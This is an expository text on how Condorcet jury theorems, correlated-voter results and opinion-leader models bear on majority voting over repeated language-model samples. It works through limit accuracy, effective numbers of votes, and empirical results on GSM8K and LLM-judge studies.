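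Reversals like this also occur in practice. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports that one model was less accurate than another on single calls but more accurate after voting. Its experiments with QNLI and QQP, two collections of two-answer language questions, also show that single-call accuracy does not determine which model gains more from repeated calls.

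Voting can help even when the average is below 1/2. Suppose θ = 0 on half the questions and 0.6 on the rest. The average is only 0.30, but voting raises accuracy towards 0.50. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in an appendix that questions with θ at exactly 0 or 1 don't affect whether accuracy rises, because no number of votes changes the result there. Tendency to competence therefore only has to hold for the values in between.

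For some families of distributions, the average accuracy determines whether majority voting raises or lowers accuracy. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) considers voters whose accuracy θ follows a beta distribution. The density at θ, for θ between 0 and 1, is proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1−θ)^(β−1), where α and β set the shape and the mean is α/(α+β). The paper proves that if the mean is above 1/2, the limit accuracy is higher than a single voter's accuracy, though it need not be 1.

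This fits the Competence-Sensitive theorem. The height of the curve at 1/2 + ε divided by its height at 1/2 − ε is

((1/2 + ε) / (1/2 − ε))^(α−β)

If the mean is above 1/2, α is larger than β, so this ratio is above 1 for every ε and tendency to competence holds. For example, with α = 2 and β = 1, the average accuracy is 0.67 and the limit accuracy is 0.75. Anyone who fits a beta distribution to a model's scores therefore assumes that voting helps whenever the average is above 1/2. This assumption rules out cases like the model with θ = 1 and θ = 0.45.

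### Jurors who share the same evidence

The formula does not explain where misleading questions come from. For human juries, Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, trace them to the evidence the jurors share. If each juror investigated the crime separately and found new, independent evidence, a larger jury would have more evidence, and Condorcet's conclusion could hold. In a courtroom, though, all the jurors see the same evidence, so adding jurors adds no evidence.

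Their model has three parts:

1. The truth (guilty or not guilty) influences the body of evidence.
2. The evidence influences the votes. Once we fix the evidence, the votes are independent of one another, and the truth makes no further difference to them.
3. Every possible body of evidence has an ideal vote, which is the verdict of a perfectly competent observer who knows that evidence and nothing else. Each juror matches the ideal vote with a probability above 1/2, which may be higher for clear evidence than for confusing evidence.

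The ideal vote can be wrong. In Dietrich and List's example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and even the best reading of the evidence points to guilt. More jurors can correct individual misreadings of the evidence, and they prove that the probability that the majority matches the ideal vote converges to 1 as the jury grows. The probability that the majority is right therefore converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which adding jurors doesn't change.

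This also limits what a unanimous verdict can prove. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and 12 jurors, each with a competence of 0.7, all vote to convict. In Condorcet's model, the probability of guilt is then 0.99996. In the shared-evidence model, with evidence that points to the truth 90% of the time, it is 0.90, and adding more unanimous jurors would not raise it. If a court convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 0.95, no jury, however large, can justify a conviction on such evidence.

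A language model's weights and prompt match the shared evidence in the second part of Dietrich and List's model almost perfectly. When a language model answers without outside tools, the truth can affect its reply only through what training left in the weights and what the user put in the prompt. Another sample uses new random numbers, which carry no information about the world.

Tools can change this, because a model that searches the web may find different pages in different samples, and a model that runs code may produce new data. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case in which several doctors each run a separate test on the same patient. It says this kind of unlimited evidence is perhaps the only case in which a majority could be infallible, but adds that something about the patient's body could make every test unreliable. Similarly, if every sample runs the same faulty simulation,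 the errors will agree however many samples there are. If every sample retrieves the same page, the samples are again like jurors who share evidence.

The third part of the model is much less secure for a language model, because nothing guarantees that a sample reads its evidence as an ideal reader would more than half the time. The clearest cases are in mathematics. When the prompt contains everything needed to derive the answer, an ideal reader would always be right, so the evidence is never misleading and Dietrich and List's limit would be 1. But a model that usually makes a plausible but wrong step can have θ below 1/2. The majority of its samples then converges to the model's more probable answer, which is wrong.

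A model's limit accuracy can therefore be below 1 either because the weights and prompt point to a wrong answer or because the model usually misinterprets them. If a false date runs through the training data, the model needs new information, such as a reliable document in the prompt, but better reasoning may be enough if it misinterprets a maths problem. Dietrich and List's theorem allows for the first kind of failure but assumes the second does not happen, so it gives an optimistic bound for a language model.

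### Do better models remove misleading questions?

One might object that only weak models have this problem. As models improve, θ should rise on every kind of question until none are misleading. Conditional competence would then hold, and a large vote would almost certainly be right.

High average accuracy limits how many questions can be misleading. Let m be the share of misleading questions. A single sample is wrong more than half the time on each of them, so they contribute more than m/2 to the average error rate, 1−s, and m is at most 2(1−s). If a model averages 95% on two-answer questions, at most 10% of them are misleading. The limit accuracy is therefore at least 2s−1, so in the limit voting can at worst double the error rate, and this possible harm shrinks to zero as s approaches 1.

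But when s is below 1, the average is consistent with a wide range of limit accuracies. An average of 95% allows a limit accuracy from about 90% to 100%. Voting removes nearly all the errors if θ = 0.95 on every question, but none if θ = 1 on 95% of the questions and 0 on the rest.

We need repeated answers to the same two-answer questions to see where a real model falls in this range, because a single score does not show whether the errors fall on the same questions each time. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 on yes-or-no checklist items about coding work. The score gives equal total weight to the items whose correct verdict is yes and those whose correct verdict is no. With the items weighted this way, the bound allows anywhere from none to 21% of them to be misleading for GPT-5.4.

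Mistakes in the answer key matter too, because an item with the wrong label looks misleading when the model reliably answers it correctly. Two groups of people labelled the whole benchmark independently and agreed on 90.4% of the items before the researchers settled the rest. On the coding items, the human reference score was 90.5, barely above GPT-5.4's.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested questions with more possible answers, drawing 16 responses from each of three models to each of the same 150 questions. The most common answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and the right answer appeared at least once among the 16 responses in 87.7%. It was missing in the other 12.3%. An answer with probability 0.2 would be missing from 16 independent samples only 2.8% of the time, so θ was probably below 0.2 on most of those questions.

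Voting can do harm on a much larger share of questions when the model is weaker. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few problems gained as much as 66 or 70 points. This study used different questions from the one with three models, so the models alone may not account for the contrast, but better models clearly can reduce the share of questions on which voting does harm.

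Some questions would mislead voters even if the voters were much more able. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a panel asked whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. The evidence may fit 2.2 or 2.4 degrees just as well, so a sensible expert will usually answer "no", which is wrong whenever 2.3 is correct. Such cases are rare because a very specific claim is seldom true, so average competence can easily be high despite them.

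Another problem with the objection is that voting doesn't affect accuracy on every question. Dietrich and Spiekermann find tendency to competence plausible because people face more easy problems than difficult ones. But once a model improves to θ = 1 on its easy questions, voting no longer changes its accuracy on them, so whether more votes help depends on the questions where its answers still vary. If θ is 1 on 80% of the questions and 0.45 on the rest, voting lowers accuracy from an average of 0.89 to a limit of 0.80. If θ is instead 0.55 on the rest, the average is only two points higher, at 0.91, but voting raises accuracy to a limit of 1.

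## Correlated voters and the effective number of votes

To calculate the limit accuracy, we need to know how often θ falls below 1/2, which requires many samples, many questions and an answer key. Researchers often report only the average accuracy s and the correlation ρ between two votes on a randomly drawn question. Several jury theorems drop the assumption of independence and use figures like these, giving conditions on the correlation under which a majority is still reliable.

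### How correlation affects the vote share

The vote share is the fraction of the n votes that are right. With two answers and an odd number of votes, the majority is right exactly when the vote share exceeds 1/2. If every voter is right with probability s, and C is the average covariance between two different votes, the vote share has mean s and variance

**V = s(1−s)/n + (1 − 1/n)·C**

The first term comes from the chance in each separate vote and disappears as n grows. The second disappears only if C does.

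When s is above 1/2, the majority can be wrong only if the vote share falls at least s − 1/2 below its mean. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity strays that far:

P(majority is wrong) ≤ V / (s − 1/2)²

*Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury* (Peleg and Zamir, 2010) uses this to prove that the majority's accuracy goes to 1 as the jury grows if the voters' average accuracy stays above 1/2 and the ratio on the right goes to 0. The voters may differ in accuracy and depend on one another in any pattern. For instance, if their covariances add up to zero or less, V is at most 1/(4n), so a jury of 1,000 with an average accuracy of 0.6 errs at most 2.5% of the time.

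### When the average covariance vanishes

Krishna Ladha had already shown in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups survives if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extends the result to a wide class of voting rules, including plurality votes and averages of numerical estimates. For a majority vote between two answers, it is enough that

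1. each voter's accuracy exceeds 1/2 by at least some fixed margin, and
2. the average covariance between different voters goes to 0 as the group grows.

The majority is then almost certain to be right in a large enough group. Both terms in the formula for V go to 0 as the group grows, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of a wrong majority also goes to 0.

Pivato's main example is a social network. Suppose each voter's errors are correlated only with those of ten friends. The covariance of two right-or-wrong votes is at most 1/4, so the average over all pairs is at most 0.025 in a group of 101 and 0.00025 in a group of 10,001. The average is small in a large group even if friends influence each other strongly, because few of the pairs are friends. The condition also allows some voters to have many connections, as long as the average number of connections grows more slowly than the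 group.

When a model is sampled repeatedly on a randomly drawn question, every pair of votes shares that question and so has covariance Var(θ), as the derivation of ρ showed. The average covariance is therefore Var(θ) however many votes are taken, which is positive unless θ is the same on every question. As the number of votes grows, V approaches Var(θ) instead of 0.

Fixing the question satisfies condition 2, but condition 1 then requires θ to be above 1/2 on that question.

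### When the correlation does not vanish

A persistent correlation does not make voting useless. Ladha's 1992 work also gives an upper limit on the average correlation below which a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. We can derive such a limit for equally accurate voters from the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which is slightly sharper:

P(majority is wrong) ≤ V / (V + (s − 1/2)²)

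A single voter is wrong with probability 1 − s. The majority does better if the right-hand side is below that. In a very large group, where V is close to ρ·s(1−s), the condition simplifies to

**ρ < (1 − 1/(2s))²**

At s = 0.75, the limit is 1/9, or about 0.11. Below this limit, a large enough vote is more accurate than a single voter for any distribution of θ, but above it voting may help or harm.

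Peleg and Zamir prove a limit in the other direction. If the majority's accuracy goes to 1, the variance of the vote share can't settle above (s − 1/2)(1 − s). For samples from one model, this has a short proof. Suppose θ is above 1/2 on every question. Then (θ − 1/2)(1 − θ) is never negative, so its average over the questions isn't either. That average equals (s − 1/2)(1 − s) − Var(θ), so Var(θ) is at most (s − 1/2)(1 − s). Dividing by s(1−s) turns this into a limit on the correlation:

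**ρ ≤ 1 − 1/(2s)**

A correlation above this limit proves that the model is right at most half the time on some of the questions. At s = 0.75, the limit is 1/3. For the smaller Llama model on GSM8K, with its average accuracy of 0.77, it is 0.35, and Bay and Yearick measured a correlation of 0.47. On some of those problems, then, half or more of the model's replies are expected to be wrong. We can infer this from two averages without looking at any single problem. (The right answer may still win a plurality there, since GSM8K problems have many possible answers.)

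A correlation below the limit doesn't guarantee that the majority's accuracy approaches 1. Peleg and Zamir show that for every pair of accuracy and correlation values within the limit, except those with perfect accuracy, some jury with those values fails to approach certainty. For exchangeable votes, they prove that the majority's accuracy goes to 1 if and only if θ is above 1/2 with probability 1, which agrees with the formula for the limit accuracy. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a similar condition for problem-solvers in general: shared causes of error keep a vote's error rate from approaching zero exactly when they can push the voters' accuracy below chance.

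A jury whose members differ in accuracy can be reliable without meeting this condition. For example, a jury could have some members who are always right and, numbering one fewer, others who all copy the same coin toss. The copiers' votes are perfectly correlated, and the average covariance does not vanish as the jury grows, yet the majority is always right. Peleg and Zamir construct families of reliable juries by adding always-right voters to an unreliable group. Samples from one model can't form such a jury, because they are all equally likely to be right.

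### Urns and small juries

In 1993 the statistician Sven Berg used urns to model dependence between jurors. Each ball drawn is one vote, and its colour marks the vote as right or wrong. Pivato's survey of the field gives results for two kinds of urn. If the balls are not replaced, the votes are negatively correlated, and Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds. In a Pólya urn, where each ball goes back with another of the same colour, the votes are positively correlated and the conclusion fails, although a group is still more reliable than one of its members.

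Suppose votes are drawn from a Pólya urn that starts with three balls for "right" and one for "wrong". The first vote is right with probability 3/4. The second is right with probability 4/5 after a right vote and 3/5 after a wrong one, so the correlation ρ between votes is 0.2. In the long run, the share of right votes settles at a random value that follows a beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 1. That value is above 1/2 with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875, so a very large jury is right 87.5% of the time.

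Economists use this urn as a model of contagion, in which each opinion makes the next person more likely to hold it. Separate samples cannot influence one another, but on random questions whose θ follows the same beta distribution, their votes have exactly the same joint probabilities as draws from the urn. We therefore can't tell from a record of right and wrong votes whether the voters persuaded each other or merely faced the same question.

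Serguei Kaniovski studied smaller juries of equally accurate voters around 2010, using a formula by the statistician R. R. Bahadur that builds joint probabilities from the correlations among pairs, triples and larger sets of voters. If we keep only the correlations between pairs and set the rest to zero, the majority of three voters is right with probability

s + s(1−s)(2s−1)(1−3ρ)

For s above 1/2, negative correlation makes the jury more accurate than an independent one, and positive correlation makes it less accurate. When ρ is above 1/3, three voters are less accurate than one.

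Kaniovski also found that enlarging a positively correlated jury can lower its accuracy up to a certain size and raise it afterwards. With s = 0.8 and ρ = 0.28, for example, accuracy is 0.800 with one voter, 0.815 with three, 0.813 with five and 0.822 with seven. The series can't continue to nine voters because the simplified formula would give some outcomes a negative probability.

This simplified model doesn't apply to four or more votes sampled from one model. For such samples, the term for four votes is proportional to the average of (θ − s)⁴, which is positive whenever θ varies. A model's accuracy can still rise and fall as votes are added, but only because of the distribution of θ.

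### The effective number of votes

The variance of the vote share gives a simple way to express correlation. The share of m independent votes has variance s(1−s)/m. For n correlated votes, the variance is s(1−s)(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. If we set the two equal and solve for m, we get the effective number of votes:

**m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)**

As n grows, m approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. It reaches half the ceiling when n is (1−ρ)/ρ.

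| Votes | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.213 | ρ = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 20 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

The formula comes from survey statistics. Five people from one household tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from them than from five people in different homes. Bay and Yearick apply the formula to language models, treating each question as a household and the samples for that question as its members.

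The effective number of votes is useful for planning a benchmark. Suppose researchers want to estimate a model's average accuracy on a large pool of questions, and ρ is 0.47. If they draw 100 questions and sample each one 40 times, their 4,000 votes are worth only about 207 independent ones. Sampling 4,000 different questions once each would give the full 4,000, so adding questions helps much more than adding samples per question.

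But the effective number of votes depends on what the researchers want to estimate. If they care only about those 100 questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty and every sample counts as an independent vote. Likewise, 100 samples on a single question estimate its θ with a standard error of at most 0.05, as 100 independent votes would, because samples on a fixed question are independent.

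### Why it does not give the accuracy of the majority

Correlated votes can have a different majority accuracy from an independent jury whose size equals their effective number. With s = 0.75 and ρ = 0.213, the effective number is at most 4.7, even for a million samples. Five independent voters who are each right 75% of the time have a majority accuracy of 0.90, but the majority accuracy of the million samples may be different.

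A normal approximation gives nearly the same figure. In the limit of many votes, the vote share has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the threshold of 1/2 is 1.25 standard deviations below the mean. A normal variable exceeds that threshold with probability 0.89.

Both calculations can be badly wrong. Consider two sets of two-answer questions:

- On set A, θ is 0.55 on half the questions and 0.95 on the other half. The average is 0.75. Every θ is 0.2 from the average, so Var(θ) = 0.04.
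- On set B, θ is 0.35 on 20% of the questions and 0.85 on 80%. The average is 0.07 + 0.68 = 0.75, and Var(θ) = 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04.

Sets A and B both have ρ = 0.04/0.1875 = 0.213, so their effective number of votes is the same at every n and has a ceiling of 4.7. But as n grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 1 in set A, where θ is above 1/2 on every question, and 0.8 in set B, where 20% of the questions are misleading (θ below 1/2).

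| | One vote | Three votes | Limit accuracy | Normal approximation to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.750 | 0.784 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Set B | 0.750 | 0.808 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

The normal approximation fails because the central limit theorem does not apply to votes that share a randomly drawn question. As votes accumulate, the vote share on each question converges to that question's θ. The distribution of vote shares over random questions therefore approaches the distribution of θ, which for these sets is two spikes rather than a bell curve. Whether the majority is right depends on which side of 1/2 each spike falls, but the variance measures only how spread out the spikes are.

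The effective number does not determine whether voting helps. If θ is 0.45 on about 31% of the questions and 0.883 on the rest, s and ρ are again 0.75 and 0.213, but the limit accuracy is 0.69, lower than the 0.75 of a single vote. The one-sided inequality puts the lowest possible limit accuracy for these values at about 0.61, so a ceiling of 4.7 votes at s = 0.75 is compatible with a limit accuracy anywhere from about 0.61 to 1.

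Bay and Yearick state that the formula is exact for the share of correct votes but does not determine which answer wins. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, treat the formula more directly as a measure of what a vote is worth. They drew 32 samples per question from three open models on GSM8K and counted a majority as correct when more than half of the samples were correct. The 32 samples had an effective number of votes between 1.7 and 2.1.

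In their results, the model with the highest effective number of votes had the lowest accuracy. Mistral-7B's 32 samples had an effective number of 2.1, and their majority was right on 42.4% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's samples had an effective number of 1.7, and their majority was right on 81.9%. Mistral's samples were less correlated than Qwen's but wrong much more often.

The same experiment shows how inaccurate predictions can be when they assume independence. For each model, the team predicted the accuracy of the 32-vote majority as if every question had the same θ. The predictions were 100.0% for Qwen and 20.6% for Mistral, but the actual accuracies were 81.9% and 42.4%. Mistral's average accuracy is below 1/2, so a majority of independent votes would be wrong about four times in five. But θ was above 1/2 on many questions, and voting preserved the right answer on those.

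A second prediction used a beta distribution for θ, matched to the measured average and correlation, and came within 1.5 points of the actual accuracy for all three models. Its error rose to 3.3 to 4.8 points when it was fitted to four votes on one half of the questions and used to predict 32-vote accuracy on the other half. That was still far below the error of 18 to 24 points from assuming independent votes.

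So s and ρ can predict the majority's accuracy fairly well if we also know the shape of the distribution. A beta distribution seems to fit GSM8K, but it does not fit sets A and B. With their average and correlation, it has a limit accuracy of about 0.87, which is wrong for both.

Yu and colleagues also use the effective number to decide when to stop sampling. Their rule estimates ρ from four votes per question and stops when another vote would add less than 0.025 to the effective number. In five tests on three benchmarks, stopping early kept between 96% and 103% of the accuracy of 32 votes. This is a real reduction in sampling, but the tests did not compare the rule with more than 32 votes. On set A, the rule would stop at 23 votes with an accuracy of about 0.84. Reaching 0.99 would take more than 400 votes, almost all of which would each add less than the rule's threshold.

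### Ten ratings worth fewer than two

Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the effective number of votes for models judging whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. They used 250 items with human labels, 150 from a benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses and 100 from a harder one. Seven open models, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, giving 52,500 ratings. One prompt withheld the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the problem itself.

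On the balanced benchmark, the correlation between two ratings by the same model ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten ratings were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Across both benchmarks, the estimated limit on how many independent ratings a model's ratings could be worth, however many were collected, ranged from 1.04 to 3.13. These limits are extrapolations, because the researchers collected only ten ratings per item.

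The study calculated the correlation separately for items with correct and incorrect responses. Otherwise, an accurate judge's ratings would appear highly correlated just because it accepts correct responses and rejects incorrect ones. But the correlation still reflects every other difference between items, so the study doesn't show that ratings depend on one another once the item is fixed.

The judges' difficulty ratings explain only part of such differences. Under one of the prompts, each judge also rated how hard the item was, and the judges called almost every item easy. Taking these ratings into account removed at most 35% of the excess variance, and less than 15% for four of the six models that allowed the comparison.

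Because the ratings are correlated, treating ten of them as independent makes the standard error about 2.7 times too small at the median. The researchers fitted a common statistical model, which assumes that ratings are independent given the true label, to estimate how often each judge accepted an incorrect response. Its 95% intervals missed the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. A version that lets the error rate vary between items had much wider intervals, which covered the rate in 90% of the combinations on the balanced benchmark.

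In these results, two models had the same effective number of votes but very different accuracy. Under the standard prompt on the balanced benchmark, ten ratings from either the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model or a 26-billion-parameter model counted as 1.12 effective votes. The error rates imply that a single rating was right about 55% of the time for the small model and 95% for the large one. Both models rated each item consistently, but the small model often repeated a wrong rating.

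A very high correlation does tell us that voting will change little. On any question, the limit accuracy differs from θ by the smaller of θ and 1−θ, which is never more than 2θ(1−θ). Averaging over the questions gives

**|limit accuracy − s| ≤ 2s(1−s)(1−ρ)**

When ρ is close to 1, the right-hand side is close to 0. For the large Gemma model, the formula limits any gain or loss from voting to about one percentage point. At s = 0.75 and ρ = 0.213, the limit is 30 percentage points, which is too loose to be very useful.

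In a simulation by Zhang and Martinez, majority voting improved accuracy less as the correlation ρ between ratings rose. They drew each item's accuracy from beta distributions and kept the average accuracy of a single rating at about 86%. A majority of ten ratings was right 99.6% of the time with no correlation and 88.5% of the time at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.9, it was no better than a single rating.

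## Opinion leaders and other influences shared by every vote

Very different causes can produce the same correlation between votes, which is one reason the correlation does not determine how reliable a large majority is. If we know the cause, we can often calculate the limit accuracy exactly, as jury theorists have done for an opinion leader, a single source that each voter copies with a fixed probability and otherwise ignores. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of lobbyists, pundits and extreme conditions that disturb many sensors at once. For samples from one model, the leader could be a hint in the prompt or a plan that every sample has to follow.

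### A leader whom voters sometimes copy

The standard model comes from Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*. It has two possible answers and works as follows:

1. The leader picks an answer, which is right with probability p. The leader does not vote.
2. Each voter forms a private judgment, which is also right with probability p. These judgments are independent of one another and of the leader's answer.
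3. Each voter separately copies the leader with probability π and otherwise votes according to the private judgment.

Once we fix the leader's answer, the votes are independent, so we can treat the cases where the leader is right and where the leader is wrong as two separate juries. If the leader is right, each voter is right with probability π + (1−π)p. This is higher than p, so when p is above 1/2, the majority of a large jury is almost certainly right.

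If the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by not copying, which gives a probability of (1−π)p. A large majority is then right only if (1−π)p is above 1/2, which means

**π < 1 − 1/(2p)**

Below this threshold, the limit accuracy is 1, because the private judgments outvote a wrong leader. Above it, a large majority always gives the leader's answer, so the limit accuracy is the leader's own accuracy, p. (At exactly the threshold, a wrong leader turns the vote into a coin toss.)

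With p = 0.7, the threshold is 0.286. At π = 0.2, when the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the limit accuracy is 1. At π = 0.4, that probability falls to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. In the limit, the majority is then wrong whenever the leader is, so its accuracy is 0.7.

| Votes | No leader | π = 0.2 | π = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
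| 101 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

The top row is the same in every column because the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, so copying the leader doesn't change an individual's accuracy. It only lowers the majority's. In the right-hand column, a majority of nine votes is more accurate than a majority of 101, because a small jury sometimes outvotes a wrong leader by luck and a large one almost never does.

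The winning margin is a poor guide to whether a shared influence has misled the voters. *Courts of Many Minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2011) compares a large group of independent voters, each right 51% of the time, with a group heavily influenced by a mistaken leader. The independent voters will probably choose the right answer by a narrow margin, while the leader's followers will choose the wrong one by a landslide.

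The model has a safe range for π because a wrong leader can lower a voter's accuracy only from p to (1−π)p. Some other shared influences have no such limit. Aksu considers a Gaussian copula, in which each vote depends on the sum of a private influence and a shared one, both normally distributed. At any positive correlation, the shared influence is occasionally large enough to push every voter's accuracy below chance, so the error rate of a majority vote does not fall to zero as voters are added.

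### How much correlation a leader creates

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates π into a correlation. The derivation resembles the one for votes on a randomly drawn question, with the leader's answer in place of the question:

1. A voter's accuracy is π + (1−π)p when the leader is right and (1−π)p when the leader is wrong. These differ by exactly π.
2. The leader is right with probability p, so the variance of the voter's accuracy is π²p(1−p). This is the covariance between two votes.
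3. Each vote is still right with probability p overall, so its own variance is p(1−p). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives

**ρ = π²**

Copying a leader correlates two votes only when both voters copy, which happens with probability π². Spiekermann and Goodin warn that the probability of following a leader is not usually the same as the correlation coefficient, and confusing them makes copying look weaker than it is. For example, voters who copy their leader 40% of the time would produce a correlation of 0.16, which a researcher might dismiss as small.

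Squaring the threshold for π gives the threshold for the correlation ρ, (1 − 1/(2p))², which is about 0.082 at p = 0.7. In this model, a correlation just above that threshold reduces the limit accuracy from 1 to 0.7.

The one-sided Chebyshev inequality gave the same expression for the limit on ρ below which a large vote is sure to be more accurate than a single voter. No higher limit can be proved from accuracy and correlation alone, because in the opinion-leader model a very large jury with ρ just above the limit is right with probability p, exactly as often as one of its members.

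A higher correlation can be harmless if it has a different cause. Question set A had a correlation of 0.213, well above the limit of 0.11 for its average accuracy, but its majority-vote accuracy still approached 1 as the number of votes grew.

### Leaders who are more or less accurate than the voters

The political theorists Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann let the leader's accuracy, q, differ from that of the voters. This doesn't change the threshold for π, which depends only on whether private judgments can outvote a wrong leader, but above the threshold the limit accuracy becomes q. If p = 0.7 and π = 0.4, a leader with q = 0.9 raises the accuracy of a single vote from 0.7 to 0.78 and gives a limit accuracy of 0.9. The limit would be 0.7 with a leader only as accurate as the voters, and 1 with no leader.

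Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, use this version of the model to argue that a better leader can make a group less accurate, because people are more willing to follow good leaders. They set p = 0.55, so the threshold is only 0.09. Their good leader is right 80% of the time, and voters copy this leader with probability 0.20. Their bad leader is right 60% of the time, and voters copy this leader with probability 0.05.

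The good leader raises a single vote's accuracy to 0.60, compared with 0.5525 for the bad leader. With 51 voters, the majority is also right more often under the good leader, about 82% of the time compared with 76%. But with 1,001 voters, the majority is right about 80% of the time under the good leader and 97% under the bad one, because only the bad leader's influence is below the threshold.

Cato and Inoue also consider voters who know both accuracies and reason perfectly about them. If the leader is more accurate than a private judgment, a rational voter who wants to be right copies the leader every time. The majority is then right with probability q, whatever the number of voters. With p = 0.55 and q = 0.6, a majority of 1,001 such voters is right 60% of the time, whereas a majority vote based on their private judgments would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

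The covariance between two votes is now π²q(1−q), and Karge shows that this holds even if the voters differ in accuracy. It is largest when q is 1/2 and falls to zero when q is 0 or 1, so a leader who is always wrong creates no correlation. With such a leader, p = 0.7 and π = 0.4 give independent votes that are each correct with probability 0.42, and the majority's accuracy tends to 0 as the number of voters grows.

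### More than two answers and unequal voters

Karge and colleagues extend the theorem to any number of answers and to voters who differ in accuracy, some of whom may be worse than chance or even malicious. They use approval voting, in which each voter may support several answers, but the theorem also covers voters who always pick one. The theorem requires only that private judgments are independent given the truth and that, averaged over the voters, the probability of privately supporting the right answer exceeds the probability for each wrong answer by at least Δp.

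If the leader is wrong, the right answer gets support only from private judgments, while a wrong answer may get support from everyone who copies the leader. The right answer's lead shrinks to at least (1−π)Δp − π, which is positive if

**π < Δp / (Δp + 1)**

Below this threshold, the probability that the right answer wins converges to 1, however accurate the leader is. With two answers and one choice per voter, Δp is p − (1−p) = 2p − 1, and the formula reduces to 1 − 1/(2p).

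Suppose voters privately choose the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The right answer's lead is 0.2, so a wrong opinion leader's answer wins a large vote if voters copy the leader with probability above 0.167. If they copy with probability 0.2, the right answer gets 32% of the vote and the leader's answer gets 36%.

The theorem also gives a guarantee for a finite group. With m possible answers and n voters, the probability that the right answer fails to win is at most

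(m−1) · [ q · exp(−nΔp²(1−π)²/2) + (1−q) · exp(−n(Δp(1−π) − π)²/2) ]

The two exponential terms cover the cases where the leader is right and where the leader is wrong. For two answers with p = q = 0.7 and π = 0.2, the bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.9 with 153 voters, although 17 are enough. In simulations by Karge and colleagues with two answers and the same target of 0.9, the bound typically required 4 to 10 times as many voters as needed, and occasionally up to 20 times as many. As π approaches the threshold, the number of voters the bound requires grows without limit, because a wrong leader leaves the right answer with almost no lead.

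### Can voters follow a leader and stay independent?

Deference is a threat in these results, and many theorists have also seen it as one. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) includes an early theorem about opinion leaders, which Owen subtitled "Think for Yourself, John". The philosopher John Rawls thought citizens' votes were clearly not independent, because public discussion influences them all.

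Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, replies that a shared influence need not destroy independence, and that deferring to a leader can make voters more accurate while keeping them independent. In his example, a leader is right 80% of the time and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Each voter is right with probability 0.6, and both are right with probability 0.36. Since 0.36 = 0.6², the voters are right independently of each other. In the comparison case, where the voters' answers are unrelated to the leader's, each voter is right only 55% of the time.

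If 101 voters could gain in the same way and remain independent, their majority's accuracy would rise from about 0.84 to 0.98. But the example only works with very few voters. When the leader is right, the two votes have a correlation of −0.28, which offsets a positive correlation when the leader is wrong. At most four voters could be related in this way, because the votes in a large group can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another.

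To see what a large group needs, suppose the votes are independent once we fix the leader's answer, as separate samples would be. Let a be a voter's accuracy when the leader is right, and b the accuracy when the leader is wrong. The covariance between two votes is

q(1−q)(a − b)²

Unless the leader is always right or always wrong, this is zero only if a = b. That condition fails for voters who copy with a fixed probability, because for them a − b = π. It can hold if voters learn from the leader's reasons and become equally accurate whether the leader is right or wrong.

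Estlund describes a reader of the *New York Times* who usually votes as its editorials advise but can detect the paper's blind spots. He contrasts this informed deference with "blind" deference, in which the voter is no more likely to agree with the leader when the leader is right. If the leader is right 70% of the time and the voter blindly agrees 70% of the time, the voter is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Blind deference makes the votes dependent, except in special cases such as an infallible leader.

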